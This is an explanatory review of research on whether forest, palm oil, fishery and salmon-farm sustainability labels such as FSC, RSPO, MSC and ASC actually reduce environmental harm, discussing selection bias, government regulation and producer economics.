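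Miteva and colleagues also compared periods of unequal length. Most of the certificates date from around 2006, so they took the forest cover lost from 2000 to 2006, subtracted the cover lost from 2006 to 2008, and compared the result across the two groups of villages. The published formula does not adjust for the first period being six years long and the second only two. Suppose certified villages lost 2 points of cover every year and the others lost 1, with certification changing nothing. The formula would give (12 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 4 points in favour of certification. Matching makes the villages similar in 2000, but it does not guarantee that they were losing forest at the same rate.

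Miteva and colleagues also found that certification had a harmful effect, increasing forest perforation (forest along the edges of interior gaps) by about 4 square kilometres per village on average. They read this as a sign of selective logging. Certified villages had less air pollution, fewer respiratory infections and less dependence on firewood, but these outcomes come from a government census that relies on village leaders' reports. All the villages also belong to four concessions, so one or two unusually good companies could account for much of the difference.

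Three of the same four concessions appear in the 2017 version of *Does Certification Change the Trajectory of Tree Cover in Working Forests*, which applies synthetic control to ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia. In most years, estimated tree loss is lower under certification, but the difference is rarely distinguishable from chance. For the Brazilian forests, Rana and Sills separated small patches of lost cover, which probably came from logging, from large patches, which more likely came from farming. Certification consistently reduced the small patches but had no consistent effect on the large ones, which may help explain the weak overall results. A logging company can change how its own crews fell trees and build roads, but it has less control over outsiders who clear land for crops.

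In the Congo Basin, the law requires logging companies to prepare a forest management plan. The plan divides a concession into areas that the company logs in rotation, usually over 25 to 30 years, and sets other areas aside for conservation and local communities. Companies are supposed to have a plan within three years, but they took nine on average. Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*, used these delays to compare concessions with and without approved plans in Cameroon, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic.

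Between 2000 and 2010, the 60 concessions whose plans dated from 2000–2005 each lost 681 fewer hectares than similar concessions without a plan, which lost 921 hectares each. This is a 74% reduction. Plans approved in 2006–2010 made no detectable difference, perhaps because they had not had time to work. The reduction was concentrated near villages and already cleared land, which is consistent with companies with plans closing old logging roads and staying out of areas they had already logged.

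The 74% figure is somewhat uncertain. It comes from matching, and when Tritsch and colleagues instead compared changes since the 1990s, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Companies that prepared their plans early may also have been more careful to begin with. An earlier study by Brandt and colleagues (2016) found more deforestation in six Congolese concessions with plans than in similar ones without.

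The same data allow a test of FSC. The 25 certified concessions lost nearly half as much forest again less than concessions without plans,

 that is, 514 fewer hectares each, where the concessions without plans lost 1,107. This difference is significant only at the 10% level. Every certified concession also had an approved plan, and when Tritsch and colleagues compared them with concessions that had a plan but no certificate, they found no significant difference. Most of the certificates were less than five years old, so a later benefit remains possible. On this evidence, though, a company that already had a plan gained little for its forest by adding FSC.

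### Palm oil plantations with little forest left

Oil palm growers clear forest to plant, so they threaten it more directly than loggers do. The main label, from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), covers about a fifth of world production. Since 2005 the RSPO has prohibited clearing land with high conservation value, and in late 2018 it added much stricter rules against deforestation.

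Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* that earlier research found RSPO certification reduced deforestation in Indonesia, but mainly on plantations with little forest left. Certified plantations had started out with more oil palm and less forest than uncertified ones, so the rule on deforestation was easy for them to follow. Deforestation also increased on land outside the official forest zone, which offset some of the benefit. A label can therefore reduce deforestation by the producers that join and still save little forest if the producers with the most forest stay out.

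Stigler and colleagues studied company pledges, which are looser than certificates. From around 2013, many palm oil companies promised not to produce or buy oil from newly deforested land. By 2020, such pledges covered roughly 83% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia. The researchers used data on mill ownership and on which plantations supplied each mill to compare 328 plantations linked to a pledge with 164 that were not.

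| | Without a pledge | With a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Annual deforestation, 2001–2012 | 7.12% | 7.10% |
| Annual deforestation, 2018–2020 | 0.62% | 0.48% |
| Change, in percentage points | −6.50 | −6.63 |

Companies largely kept their pledges, and deforestation on the plantations covered fell by more than 90%. But it fell almost as much on plantations without a pledge. The difference between the two changes is 0.12 points, with a standard error of 0.67, so the comparison gives no clear evidence that the pledges reduced deforestation.

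Stigler and colleagues offer several reasons for the general decline. By 2012 the remaining forest covered only about a tenth of the plantations' area, so there was little left to clear. Palm oil prices were lower in 2018–2020 than before, and the Indonesian government had introduced moratoria on new plantation permits and on clearing deep peat.

This result is only weak evidence against the pledges. Without them, the first group would have been losing about 0.6% a year by 2018–2020, so even a pledge that stopped all deforestation could have lowered the rate by only 0.6 percentage points. That is less than one standard error, too small for the study to detect. The pledges may also have discouraged clearing by growers outside the scheme who hoped to sell to a committed buyer later, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. The study does show that high compliance alone is very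 little evidence that a promise changed anything.

### Why the results differ

The amount of forest under threat explains part of the pattern. In Chile, companies were converting more than 2% of their natural forest a year, so a ban could prevent a lot of loss. The Mexican forests were losing 0.11% a year, and the four Congo Basin countries lost 1.15% of their forest over a whole decade. Where losses are that low, even a successful label can save only a small area, and a study needs a very large sample to detect the effect. This probably also applies to Cameroon and Peru, where other researchers found that FSC reduced deforestation by less than 0.1%, as Tritsch and colleagues report.

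Even where the threat of clearing is high, certification may do little to prevent it if someone other than the certified company is clearing the land. The Chilean companies owned the land and decided what to plant on it, and the rule they accepted directly targeted the outcome that Heilmayr and Lambin measured. FSC's rules for a logging concession cover many other things, from workers' rights to road building, and most of them don't directly affect whether a farmer clears land at the concession's edge.

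The evidence on forest degradation is also mixed. This matters because defenders of certification can fairly object that deforestation is the wrong test for a label that permits logging. Certified logging left fewer small gaps in Brazil but more perforated forest in Kalimantan. In Honduras, according to the literature survey by Blackman and colleagues, certified plots had more environmentally friendly practices but fewer young trees growing back than conventional plots. In Sweden, neither FSC nor its rival PEFC reduced violations of the rules that protect the most valuable habitats during felling. Researchers who looked more closely have not consistently found the benefits that satellites might miss.

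A third influence on the results is whether the law already requires what the label requires, as it did in Sweden. A label that repeats a legal duty can help only by making companies obey it. In the Congo Basin, concessions with approved management plans had much less deforestation, whether or not they also had FSC certification. In Indonesia, government moratoria may have restrained growers both with and without pledges. In Chile, by contrast, the native forest law was stuck in parliament when the labels and the moratorium took effect, so the private rules added protection that the state had not provided.

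Reviews of this research have been fairly pessimistic. In 2015 Blackman and colleagues knew of six forest certification studies that tried to correct for selection, and they counted all but the Kalimantan study as consistent with their own finding of no effect in Mexico. Komives and colleagues (2018), whose review Tritsch and colleagues cite, concluded that the evidence increasingly suggested FSC had no effect on forest loss, except in Chile. Studies that do not correct for selection tend to be more favourable.

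The effects of both private and public rules can also vary over time. Stigler and colleagues expect palm oil pledges to matter more if prices rise or the government relaxes its restrictions, because committed companies would then have to turn down profitable clearing. In Brazil, deforestation began rising again around 2015 after a decade of decline. Indonesia has not yet had a comparable test, since clearing stayed low in the year after palm oil prices began to recover in 2021.

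## What certification has changed in fisheries

Most of the evidence on how MSC certification affects fish comes from stock assessments, which are estimates of the size of a fish population. Scientists make these estimates, usually for a government agency, by fitting a model to catch records and survey results.

A stock is a population of fish or shellfish, usually of one species in one area. MSC certifies fisheries, which are groups of boats, and several fisheries may share a stock. A certified fishery may account for only a small part of the catch, so the stock can shrink or recover because of what uncertified boats do.

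Researchers describe the state of a stock with two ratios. Relative biomass is the stock's weight divided by its target weight, at which it can support the largest catch year after year. If the target is 100,000 tonnes and the stock weighs 125,000, its relative biomass is 1.25. Relative fishing pressure is the share of the stock that boats catch each year divided by the share that would hold the stock at its target in the long run, and a value above 1 means overfishing.

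Stocks fluctuate naturally, so even if managers aim for the target, about half of their stocks are likely to be below it at any time. Falling below the danger limit is more serious, because the stock may then produce too few young fish. Agencies set this limit in different ways, but it is often about half the target.

### The label picks out healthy stocks

*Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. It also looked separately at 25 of the uncertified stocks, whose fisheries had been advised not to continue with certification after MSC's confidential pre-assessment.

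| | Certified | All uncertified | Advised not to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 45 | 179 | 25 |
| Biomass above target | 74% | 44% | 16% |
| Fishing pressure below the sustainable maximum | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| Biomass below target and overfishing continuing | 9% | 28% | 44% |

The label therefore helps shoppers who want fish from a healthy stock. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 25 stocks had already been judged likely to fail MSC's rules on stock health in a pre-assessment.

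Certified stocks had also grown by about 45% over the previous ten years, compared with 9% for uncertified stocks. But 40% of the certified stocks had received their first certificate within the last two years, so much of that growth came before certification. The two groups had diverged in the 1980s, before MSC started certifying fisheries in 1999. Gutiérrez and colleagues, some of whom worked for MSC, concluded that the certified stocks were already doing well before they were certified. A large part of the gap in the table is therefore selection bias.

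*Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance*, a later comparison of 82 certified and 95 uncertified stocks, found much the same pattern. About 9% of the certified stocks were below the danger limit, compared with 26% to 33% of the uncertified ones, depending on the year. The median certified stock was about 30% above its target, while the median uncertified stock was nearly 20% below. The researchers counted a stock as certified even if its fishery had since lost its certificate or withdrawn, so the label doesn't look better merely because failing fisheries dropped out.

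They also adjusted for the size and price of the catch, the region and the type of fish, because these affect which fisheries seek certification. They did not adjust for how well governments managed each stock, which is probably the most important common cause of certification and healthy stocks. A government that sets sensible catch limits will tend to have both healthier stocks and fisheries that can pass an audit. The researchers write that their results "should not be taken as evidence of causal influence". Nine of the ten worked or had worked for MSC, which makes the disclaimer more convincing.

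### Labels compared with government measures

Melnychuk, Lees and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Comparing voluntary and government-mandated management measures for meeting sustainable fishing targets*. They collected the management histories of 301 stocks from 1950 to 2020 and asked whether biomass and fishing pressure changed after government or eco-label interventions. Of these stocks, 99 were fished by fisheries that had entered MSC assessment, and 55 had been part of a Fishery Improvement Project, like the one in the Bahamas.

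To compare such different measures, the researchers gave each stock a set of scores between 0 and 1 for every year.

| Measure | How the score works |
|---|---|
| MSC, after entering assessment | 0.1 as a base, 0.75 with an open condition, 1 during a suspension |
| MSC, between pre-assessment and entry | 0.2 if the pre-assessment predicted a pass, 0.8 if it predicted failure on either stock health or management, 1 if on both |
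| Improvement project | Rises with the number of activities under way and reaches 1 at ten |
| Government measures for the stock | 0.2 each for scientific surveys, full stock assessments, catch limits, harvest control rules and individual quotas |
| National and international measures | One third each for an exclusive fishing zone, an international fishing agreement and a major fisheries law |
| Government rebuilding plan | 1 while the plan is in force |

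They multiplied the MSC and project scores by the fishery's share of the total catch. A certified fishery that takes 40% of the catch and has an open condition adds 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to its stock's score, while the same fishery without a condition adds only 0.04. A high score therefore means that a fishery with a large share of the catch must improve or risk losing its certificate, or has already had it suspended. They counted only conditions and suspensions about stock health or management, because those about wider ecosystem damage have less to do with stock size.

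Conditions are a sensible place to look for an effect, and they are common. Of the 88 stocks in the data with a certified fishery by 2020, 74 had at least one fishery with such a condition for a year or more, and 13 had a fishery under suspension.

The model related yearly changes in each stock's biomass and fishing pressure to these scores. It adjusted for the stock's biomass at the start of the year, since depleted stocks tend to grow and abundant ones to shrink, and for traits such as habitat and body size. For the main results, the researchers combined the two kinds of voluntary measure into one score and the government measures, except rebuilding plans, into another.

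The clearest effect came from rebuilding plans. Governments usually adopt these plans when a stock is in poor condition, and the plans typically cut the permitted catch substantially. Fishing pressure dropped sharply in the first year of a plan, and biomass, which had been falling, then began to rise. Some depleted stocks would have recovered anyway, but this can hardly explain why fishing dropped suddenly just as the plan began. The other government measures also reduced fishing pressure.

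The result for labels is harder to interpret. Biomass grew faster when the voluntary score was higher, and Melnychuk and colleagues traced this to MSC conditions and suspensions. But fishing pressure did not fall. Conditions should help a stock recover mainly by getting boats to catch less, so the label may not have caused the growth in biomass. Some conditions may also have begun when the stock was already recovering. The researchers suggest that better monitoring and more open management could have helped indirectly, but they did not test this.

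They also projected the future of an average, heavily fished stock. When they added certification to a medium level of government management, with five years of preparation and then five with an open condition, biomass hardly changed and fishing pressure rose somewhat. When they added a rebuilding plan to a high level of management, the stock was growing towards its target after ten years. The first projection is very uncertain, so it doesn't show that certification increases fishing.

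Improvement projects had no clear effect on either measure. The estimated effects were more fishing and less biomass, but neither was statistically significant. Fisheries may start these projects because their stocks are already declining, which would make the projects look worse than they are. Most of the projects were also recent, and some dealt mainly with problems other than stock size.

### Labels arrive where governments already manage well

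High scores for labels never occurred with low scores for government management, and appeared mostly where governments had already adopted six or seven of the eight measures in the data. The study can therefore show what a label adds to good government management, which seems to be little, but not whether a label could replace it.

A label might instead work by persuading governments to act. Melnychuk and colleagues checked whether governments adopted more measures in the one, three and five years after a stock had a high voluntary score. They found no consistent pattern, though a government that already has seven of the eight measures can adopt only one more. In a few cases, including one in the Bahamas, a fishery worked towards certification before the government adopted its harvest control rule. If the label prompted such a rule, any benefit would appear in the model as an effect of government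 action, so the label's total effect could be larger than the estimate.

The study's main weakness is self-selection, which the researchers say they did not correct for. A fishery is less likely to seek certification if its stock has been declining for several years, which should make certified stocks look better in the model than they would if fisheries joined at random. The positive result for biomass is therefore more doubtful than the finding of no effect on fishing pressure.

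On average, biomass was already fairly high and fishing pressure fairly low in the ten years before a stock's first MSC assessment, and both stayed that way for the next ten. MSC's defenders can reasonably reply that this stability is a success if the label kept these fisheries from getting worse. But many had been in good condition for years without a certificate, so there is no strong reason to assume they were about to decline.

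Seven of the study's 20 authors, including the first and last, gave MSC as an affiliation, and MSC helped fund it along with WWF and a group of Seattle fishing companies. These ties would be more worrying if the study had found a large benefit from certification. They still matter for the scores, because values such as the 0.75 for a condition are the researchers' own judgement. The stocks are also not typical of the world's fisheries, since most are in rich countries that can afford regular stock assessments. A label might have more effect where the government does less to manage fishing.

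### The case that fisheries improve before they join

The best argument for MSC is that these comparisons start too late and miss what fisheries improve while they prepare, as in the Bahamas.

*An evaluation of the environmental changes in fisheries* (Martin, Cambridge and colleagues, 2012) examined 447 fisheries that had gone through pre-assessment. Auditors told 83% of them to make significant improvements before applying. This is good evidence that the standard is more than a formality for most fisheries that consider it. According to Gutiérrez and colleagues, the auditors advised 55% of the 447 not to enter full assessment, mostly because of major weaknesses in management.

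Among fisheries that needed substantial improvements, the proportion of performance indicators scoring above 80, the best-practice level, rose by 22% between pre-assessment and certification and by another 16% over the next five years. Martin and colleagues also found that higher scores were associated with environmental gains, such as larger stocks and new protected areas, and that the fisheries with the most to fix improved the most.

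This fits the middle group in the joining model, the producers that change something modest in order to qualify. But auditors' scores are weaker evidence than stock assessments, for several reasons:

- A fishery chooses and pays the auditor who scores it.
- Some of the increase is built into the system. A fishery that does not reach the required scores gets no certificate, so it never appears in the "after" group. One that fails to meet its conditions can lose its certificate, so scores should rise among those that keep it.
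- A score can rise because a fishery has collected better data, even if its boats fish exactly as before. Martin and colleagues count greater certainty about a fishery's impact as one of the improvements. That certainty is valuable to managers, but it does not put more fish in the sea.
- As with FSC's correction requests, there is no comparison group, because auditors do not score fisheries that never considered certification.

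Stock assessments have problems too, and scientists often revise them years later. But agencies assess both certified and uncertified stocks, generally for reasons unrelated to the label.

The pre-assessment scores in the study by Melnychuk and colleagues allow a test of this argument against biomass data. If preparation helps stocks, biomass should grow faster between a poor pre-assessment and entry into full assessment. The researchers found this effect when they gave more weight to commercially valuable stocks, but not when they weighted all stocks equally. That difference is plausible, because a valuable fishery has more to gain from certification and can afford more preparation, but a result that depends on the weighting is only suggestive. The typical gap between pre-assessment and entry was also just under two years, which gives a fish population little time to respond.

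There is therefore fairly good evidence that fisheries improve their plans, data and management rules before entry, but much weaker evidence that the number of fish increases. Many fisheries seem to do some work to qualify, but it is still unclear how much of it they would have done anyway.

### The dispute over overfished certified stocks

Critics have argued that the label does not even reliably separate healthy stocks from overfished ones. In 2012, Froese and Proelss concluded that about 30% of certified stocks were subject to overfishing or smaller than the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. MSC staff and advisers replied that the pair had used an unusual definition of "overfished", misidentified some of the stocks and ignored MSC's rebuilding conditions. They also pointed out that a healthy stock is below its target size about half the time.

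In *Assessment of MSC-certified fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic* (2016), Opitz, Hoffmann and colleagues, including Froese, tried to avoid the argument about methods by using only the official assessments of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). ICES advises European governments on catches, and MSC's certifiers also use its figures. Of the 31 certified stocks, 21 had data on fishing pressure for their first certified year, and boats were overfishing 11 of those 21. In the last certified year with data, boats were overfishing 7 of 16 stocks. At the start, 4 of 25 stocks were outside "safe biological limits", compared with 5 of 24 at the end.

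MSC had argued that some stocks in poor condition could be certified because the label's conditions would improve them. Opitz and colleagues found no significant change in either fishing pressure or stock size after an average of about four years. The median stock's fishing pressure fell by 11%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 25% to a rise of 6%, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They also had no uncertified stocks for comparison.

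*Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance* raises that last objection and adds that Opitz and colleagues overlooked later revisions to the assessments. It examines the eight certified stocks that were below the danger limit in 2017 or 2018, all in the Northeast Atlantic. When their fisheries were certified, official advice put six of the stocks above the limit, and the other two had no estimate but did not seem heavily fished. Later assessments showed that four of the eight had already been below the limit at that time. Certifiers placed conditions on fisheries for all eight stocks and later suspended fisheries for seven of them.

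The certifiers reasonably relied on the best advice at the time. But the fisheries on four of the stocks left MSC while suspended, which kept the label accurate without helping the fish. Suspension can therefore help the label distinguish sustainable fisheries from others even when it doesn't change how a fishery operates.

Part of the disagreement is about when to suspend a fishery's certificate. Opitz and colleagues used a precautionary level above the danger limit, and they wanted any overfishing to lead to immediate suspension. MSC lets a fishery keep its certificate while a below-target stock rebuilds, as long as the stock stays above the danger limit. Both sides can be right about the facts. Certified stocks are healthier than others on average, but some are still subject to overfishing, which many shoppers would not expect from a sustainability label.

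As with the logging concessions, a label does little when people outside the certified group cause much of the harm. Two of the suspensions that Opitz and colleagues describe show how little control a certified fleet may have over the state of its stock. Sea bass fishing reached three times the sustainable maximum while a Dutch rod-and-line fishery held a certificate for the species, though its small-scale method was probably not the main cause. Atlantic mackerel fisheries lost their certificates in 2012 because governments could not agree on how to manage the stock, and regained them only in 2016.

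### What fishers earn from the label

MSC-labeled fish often sells for around 10% more in shops, though the premium varies by species, country and retailer, according to the review of earlier work in Andersson and Hammarlund's *The effect of eco-certification on demand* (2023).

Certification's effect on prices at the dock is less consistent. Alaskan chum and pink salmon gained a premium after certification, but sockeye, chinook, coho and halibut did not. Small Baltic cod sold for about 11% more while certified, but the price of large cod did not rise. Octopus fishers in Asturias, in northern Spain, received the largest of these premiums, an estimated 25%.

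Most of these fisheries joined as a whole, which makes it hard to find a good comparison. Andersson and Hammarlund found a better comparison in the Swedish Norway lobster fishery, where each boat decides whether to join and certified and uncertified boats fish the same waters. They applied difference-in-differences to daily sales records from January 2012 to January 2018, comparing 65 boats that joined on the first day, in January 2015, with 56 that stayed out. The two groups' prices had followed similar trends before certification.

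Over the whole period, certification had no significant effect on the price or the quantity sold. The estimated premium was 1 krona per kilo, with a 95% interval from about −5.5 to 7.5 kronor. Trawled lobster had sold for an average of 100 kronor per kilo before certification, so a lasting premium of 10% is unlikely. The fishers' organisation charged members 1 krona per kilo for the certificate, so on the central estimate the boats roughly broke even.

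The average doesn't show that certified boats gained briefly. In the first five months, they received about 16 kronor more per kilo, and nearly all of this went to trawlers. In the next six months, their prices were about 10 kronor lower than expected, and after that there was no clear difference. Andersson and Hammarlund suggest that the premium disappeared as more certified lobster reached the market.

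Boats nevertheless kept joining, from 69 on the first day to 123 three years later. Andersson and Hammarlund think the main attraction was access to large buyers. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop, for example, requires MSC certification for frozen Norway lobster. In 2017, certified boats sold an estimated 8 kilos more per selling day than they would have without certification, which fits this explanation. Joining also required little beyond paying the fee and keeping a diary of bycatch, the animals caught by accident. A modest reward was therefore enough to make joining worthwhile, but it probably would not have covered a costly change in how the boats fished.

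From 2012, the Western Australian government paid much of the cost of certification and of the scientific work needed to qualify, providing AU$14.56 million. All 50 of the state's fisheries went through pre-assessment, and ten were later certified. For *Shifting focus* (2020), van Putten, Longo and colleagues, some of whom worked for MSC, interviewed people connected with seven certified fisheries that operate in or from the state. Only a few of the fisheries had gained economically, partly because little of their catch reached shops with the MSC logo on it. The more common benefits were greater public acceptance of fishing and smoother dealings with the government, and interviewees disagreed about whether these were worth the cost.

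## What certification has changed in fish farming

Certified fish farmers report real changes in how they work, but the available comparisons cannot show how much the label reduced environmental harm. There is much less evidence on farm labels than on labels for forests or wild fish, even though a farm should be easier to evaluate than a fishery. A single company usually owns a farm's pens, buys the feed and orders the medicine, whereas fishing boats share their stock with other boats.

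### What the labels check

Most research on farm labels concerns salmon, which grow in open net pens in the sea. Sea lice are parasites that feed on the fish, and their larvae drift to other farms and to wild salmon. Labels limit the average number of lice per fish. They also cover medicine use, escaped fish (which can mix with depleted wild stocks), the condition of the seabed under the pens, and whether the feed comes from overfished stocks or deforested land.

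Certified farms publish some of these figures. The salmon company Mowi (2020) reported an "unexplained loss" of 0.30% at one of its certified Chilean farms. The loss is the number of fish stocked minus those harvested, found dead or reported as escaped, so 0.30% would be 3,000 fish on a farm that stocked a million. The same report gives weekly lice counts, which rose from 0.1 mature females per fish in early April 2019 to nearly 3 in mid-July.

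ASC has two large rivals, GLOBALG.A.P. and Best Aquaculture Practices (BAP). *Level up or game over*, a study of eight salmon standards, describes how they differ.

| Label | What it certifies | Farm audits | Rule on neighbouring farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | Each farm, for three years | Yearly | Take part in an area-based management scheme |
| BAP | Each farm | Yearly when possible | Coordinate with neighbours that are in BAP or in an area agreement |
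| GLOBALG.A.P. | The company | Yearly, at a selection of its farms | Have an area management plan |

Of the eight, only ASC had rules on deforestation caused by growing soy for feed. It was also the only one to deal with greenhouse gases, though it set no limit on emissions and only asked farms to record them.

### What ASC adds to the law

*Governing the salmon farming industry* (Luthman, Jonell and Troell, 2019) compared ASC's salmon standard with the law in Norway, Chile, Scotland and British Columbia. ASC was stricter on feed, fish health, wildlife and waste. Its main advantages were its limits on escapes, antibiotics and wild fish in feed. The gap between ASC and the law was widest in Chile and narrowest in Norway.

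This comparison measures what the label could add if every farm did exactly what the law required. The label adds less if farms already do better than that. It could add more where auditors catch farms breaking the law, but the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *What a difference a label makes* (2019) explains that the researchers assumed full compliance.

Norway, where ASC adds least, is also the main producer of ASC-certified salmon, according to *The failure of ASC salmon labeling in Norway and the UK* (2022). This is partly because Norway grows about half the world's farmed salmon, but the joining model also predicts it, since a farm that already obeys strict laws has less to change.

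### Comparisons of certified and uncertified farms

*Conservation Impacts of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (Komives, Arton and colleagues, 2018) found 32 studies published since 2011 that could attribute a conservation result to a label. Only two were about fish farming, and both compared ASC-certified farms with uncertified ones in Vietnam.

WWF and ASC carried out the first study themselves, interviewing farmers at nine certified and five uncertified farms raising pangasius, a kind of catfish, and at six certified and five uncertified shrimp farms. The certified farms used fewer chemicals and drugs and less fuel, but the samples were too small for firm conclusions. The second study, by Nhu and colleagues (2016), compared the total resources and pollution involved in producing pangasius at ten certified and 212 uncertified farms. The certified farms did significantly better on every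 measure except freshwater nutrient pollution, where the result was unclear.

Neither study had data from before certification, so the certified farms may have been cleaner all along. Komives and colleagues, some of whom worked for standards organisations, called the evidence on aquaculture "still very weak".

Certified and uncertified farms can differ because of where they are. *Social and Environmental Monitoring of the ASC Certification* (Montenegro, Arroyo and van Gastel, 2018), a report for WWF Chile, covered nine certified and six uncertified salmon farms belonging to one company. The highest phosphorus reading was 0.4 milligrams per litre at the certified farms and 1.4 at the uncertified ones. The gap was just as large 500 metres away from the farms, where the highest readings were 0.6 and 1.6. The certified farms were in a channel fed by a river and the others were in a more oceanic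 archipelago, so the difference probably came from the water and not from how the company ran the farms.

The seabed was in slightly better condition at certified farms. The sediment had somewhat more oxygen and more species, although one of the most common species was a worm that thrives in organic waste. Most of the farms had been certified for only a few months when sampling began, and Montenegro and colleagues note that changes in seabed life may take five years to show up clearly. They did not attribute any change in nutrients to certification. About 150 people in nearby communities took part in interviews and group discussions. They did not know which farms were certified and thought all the farms operated in the same way.

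ASC's own monitoring report is more positive. According to Fish Farming Expert's *Certification shown to improve salmon farms says ASC*, the report found that farms improve the longer they stay in the programme. But the farms that stay longest may be those that were improving anyway. The report also found that companies pass on what they learn to their uncertified farms. If they do, comparing certified and uncertified farms within one company would understate the label's effect.

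In *Sustainability outcomes of aquaculture eco‐certification*, Rector, Filgueira and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and still could not say how far certification improves farms' environmental or social results. They suggested that other forms of governance might do better.

### What certified producers report

*Becoming certified, becoming sustainable* (Amundsen and Osmundsen, 2020) draws on 22 interviews with managers and specialists at ten salmon companies in Norway, six in Chile and one in Scotland. Researchers also interviewed two auditors and attended audits, including a five-day ASC audit of four sites. The interviews covered eight labels, so they do not test ASC alone.

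Most companies said they had made significant changes because of certification. They reported better waste management, risk assessments and record-keeping, and some had set up whole departments to handle the work. Several Chilean producers mentioned better overtime pay. A few said little changed after the first round of adjustments. In Norway, where labour law is strict, producers saw the rules on workers' rights mostly as paperwork.

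These accounts are decent evidence that labels change procedures, because the managers described specific things they had done. They are weaker evidence of environmental benefit. All the companies already had experience with certification, and managers have some reason to make an expensive process sound worthwhile. Amundsen and Osmundsen also warn that new procedures may not affect work at the pens, since production workers have little to do with the standards and audits take place mainly elsewhere.

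The interviews also show selection effects directly. When a label certifies farms individually, companies may start with those closest to meeting the rules. A company with 20 farms could therefore certify its best five, report excellent results and leave the other 15 unchanged.

Some rules may also produce worse data. ASC allowed no more than nine deadly incidents involving predators, such as birds and seals, over two years. Auditors in Norway and Chile said the number depends partly on how many predators live nearby, and that a fixed limit encourages farms to underreport.

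### When every farm passes and the bay fails

A certificate usually covers one farm, but lice, disease and waste from many farms build up in the same water. Suppose a bay can hold 600,000 mature female lice before they kill too many young wild salmon. Ten farms keep a million fish each, and a label allows 0.1 lice per fish. Every farm averages 0.08 and passes comfortably, yet the bay contains:

```
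10 farms × 1,000,000 fish × 0.08 lice per fish = 800,000 lice
```

With five farms the total would have been 400,000, well within the limit. The label's rule is per fish, so it does not get stricter as more farms open.

The standard owner could tighten the limit to 0.02. If all ten farms complied, the bay would have 200,000 lice. But if seven farms gave up the label and stayed at 0.08, the total would be 620,000. The three farms still certified would have cut their lice by 75%, but the bay would still be over its limit.

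Real farms do affect each other at long range. Lavoie and Nøstbakken (2025), in *Firm size and environmental effort under spatial externalities*, report that lice larvae typically drift 10 to 80 kilometres. A Norwegian salmon farm has on average about 13 active farms, run by five companies, within 25 kilometres. When one farm removes its lice, it pays the whole cost, but its neighbours get part of the benefit. In Lavoie and Nøstbakken's model, each company chooses the effort e that gives it the largest net gain:

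```
net gain = s × f(E) − (c/2) × e²
```

Here s is the company's share of the salmon in the area, E is everyone's combined effort, f(E) is the damage this effort prevents, and c sets the cost of treatment. A company with a fifth of the salmon counts only a fifth of the benefit, so it treats less often than would be best for the whole area.

Norwegian data fit this prediction. Companies with a local share five percentage points higher were 0.4 percentage points more likely to treat a farm in any given week. For a cluster of nine farms, that comes to one or two extra treatments a year.

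The model also suggests a form of leakage. A farm gains less from each treatment when its neighbours are already treating, so if a label makes certified farms treat more, uncertified farms nearby may treat less.

Labels are meant to address the wider area too, but 1,325 of the 1,916 indicators examined in *Level up or game over* set requirements only for the individual site, even though many of these are intended to reduce harm elsewhere. Rector, Filgueira and Grant (2023) interviewed auditors, salmon producers and label staff for *From farm sustainability to ecosystem sustainability* and found that labels also rely on auditors' judgement and local regulations. ASC's *Regulatory Processes for Setting Sensitive Period and Sea lice Thresholds* (2022), a report prepared for its advisers on lice, makes a case for regional limits and examines whether ASC could rely on national rules to set them.

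A government can regulate every farm in an area. Since 2017, Norway has divided its coast into 13 production areas, and every two years it assesses how many young wild salmon die from lice in each. Farms in a green area may grow, those in a yellow area may not, and those in a red area must cut their capacity, even if their own lice counts are low. A voluntary label cannot impose these limits on farms that have not joined.

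*The environmental effectiveness of sea lice regulation* (2020) found that stricter Norwegian limits reduced lice on farms, but that the extra treatments harmed the salmon and killed more of them. A label that reported only lice counts would show the reduction in lice but not the harm to the salmon.

### Farms that cannot afford the label

The benefit of certification grows with a farm's output, but much of the cost does not. The joining model in the earlier section left this out by giving every producer the same benefit and audit fee. Suppose certification is worth $50 per tonne and costs $10,000 a year in fees and record-keeping. A farm that produces 2,000 tonnes gains $90,000 a year by certifying, while one that produces 10 tonnes loses $9,500, even if it already meets every rule.

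Certified salmon farms seem to be unusually large. SeaChoice, a Canadian campaign coalition, reported in its *ASC Salmon Standard Global Review* that ASC-certified farms made up only about 11% of the industry's farms but produced 27% of its output. On those figures, the average certified farm produced about three times as much as the average uncertified one.

The problem is probably worse for shrimp. Most shrimp farmers in many countries are family smallholders, according to *Evaluating antimicrobial resistance in the global shrimp industry*, and larger farms can more easily afford the audits and bookkeeping. The review adds that certification has little influence on hatcheries or on shrimp sold domestically, because it matters mainly to export buyers.

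Small farms cannot count on a higher price to help cover the cost of certification. Hammarlund, Svensson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the economic research, most of it on Europe, in *Eco-Certification in Aquaculture*. They found the evidence on price premiums for producers inconclusive and suggested that market access may matter more. But if large buyers insist on a certificate, a small farm that cannot afford one may lose customers even if it has done nothing wrong.

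It is less clear that small farms have the most to change. Some may lack the equipment or training to control disease and waste. Others may use few chemicals because they cannot afford them, as with the Colombian coffee growers. Either way, a label that excludes small farms cannot improve their practices, and a study of certified farms will not show how certification would have affected them.

### What Norway's public data make possible

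Every Norwegian salmon farm with fish in its pens must report its lice counts and treatments each week, and anyone can look up the results. Lavoie and Nøstbakken combined these reports with production and ownership records to get 278,117 weekly observations from 1,011 farms between 2012 and 2021. ASC-certified farms elsewhere also publish lice counts, but without the same data for uncertified farms, researchers have nothing to compare them with.

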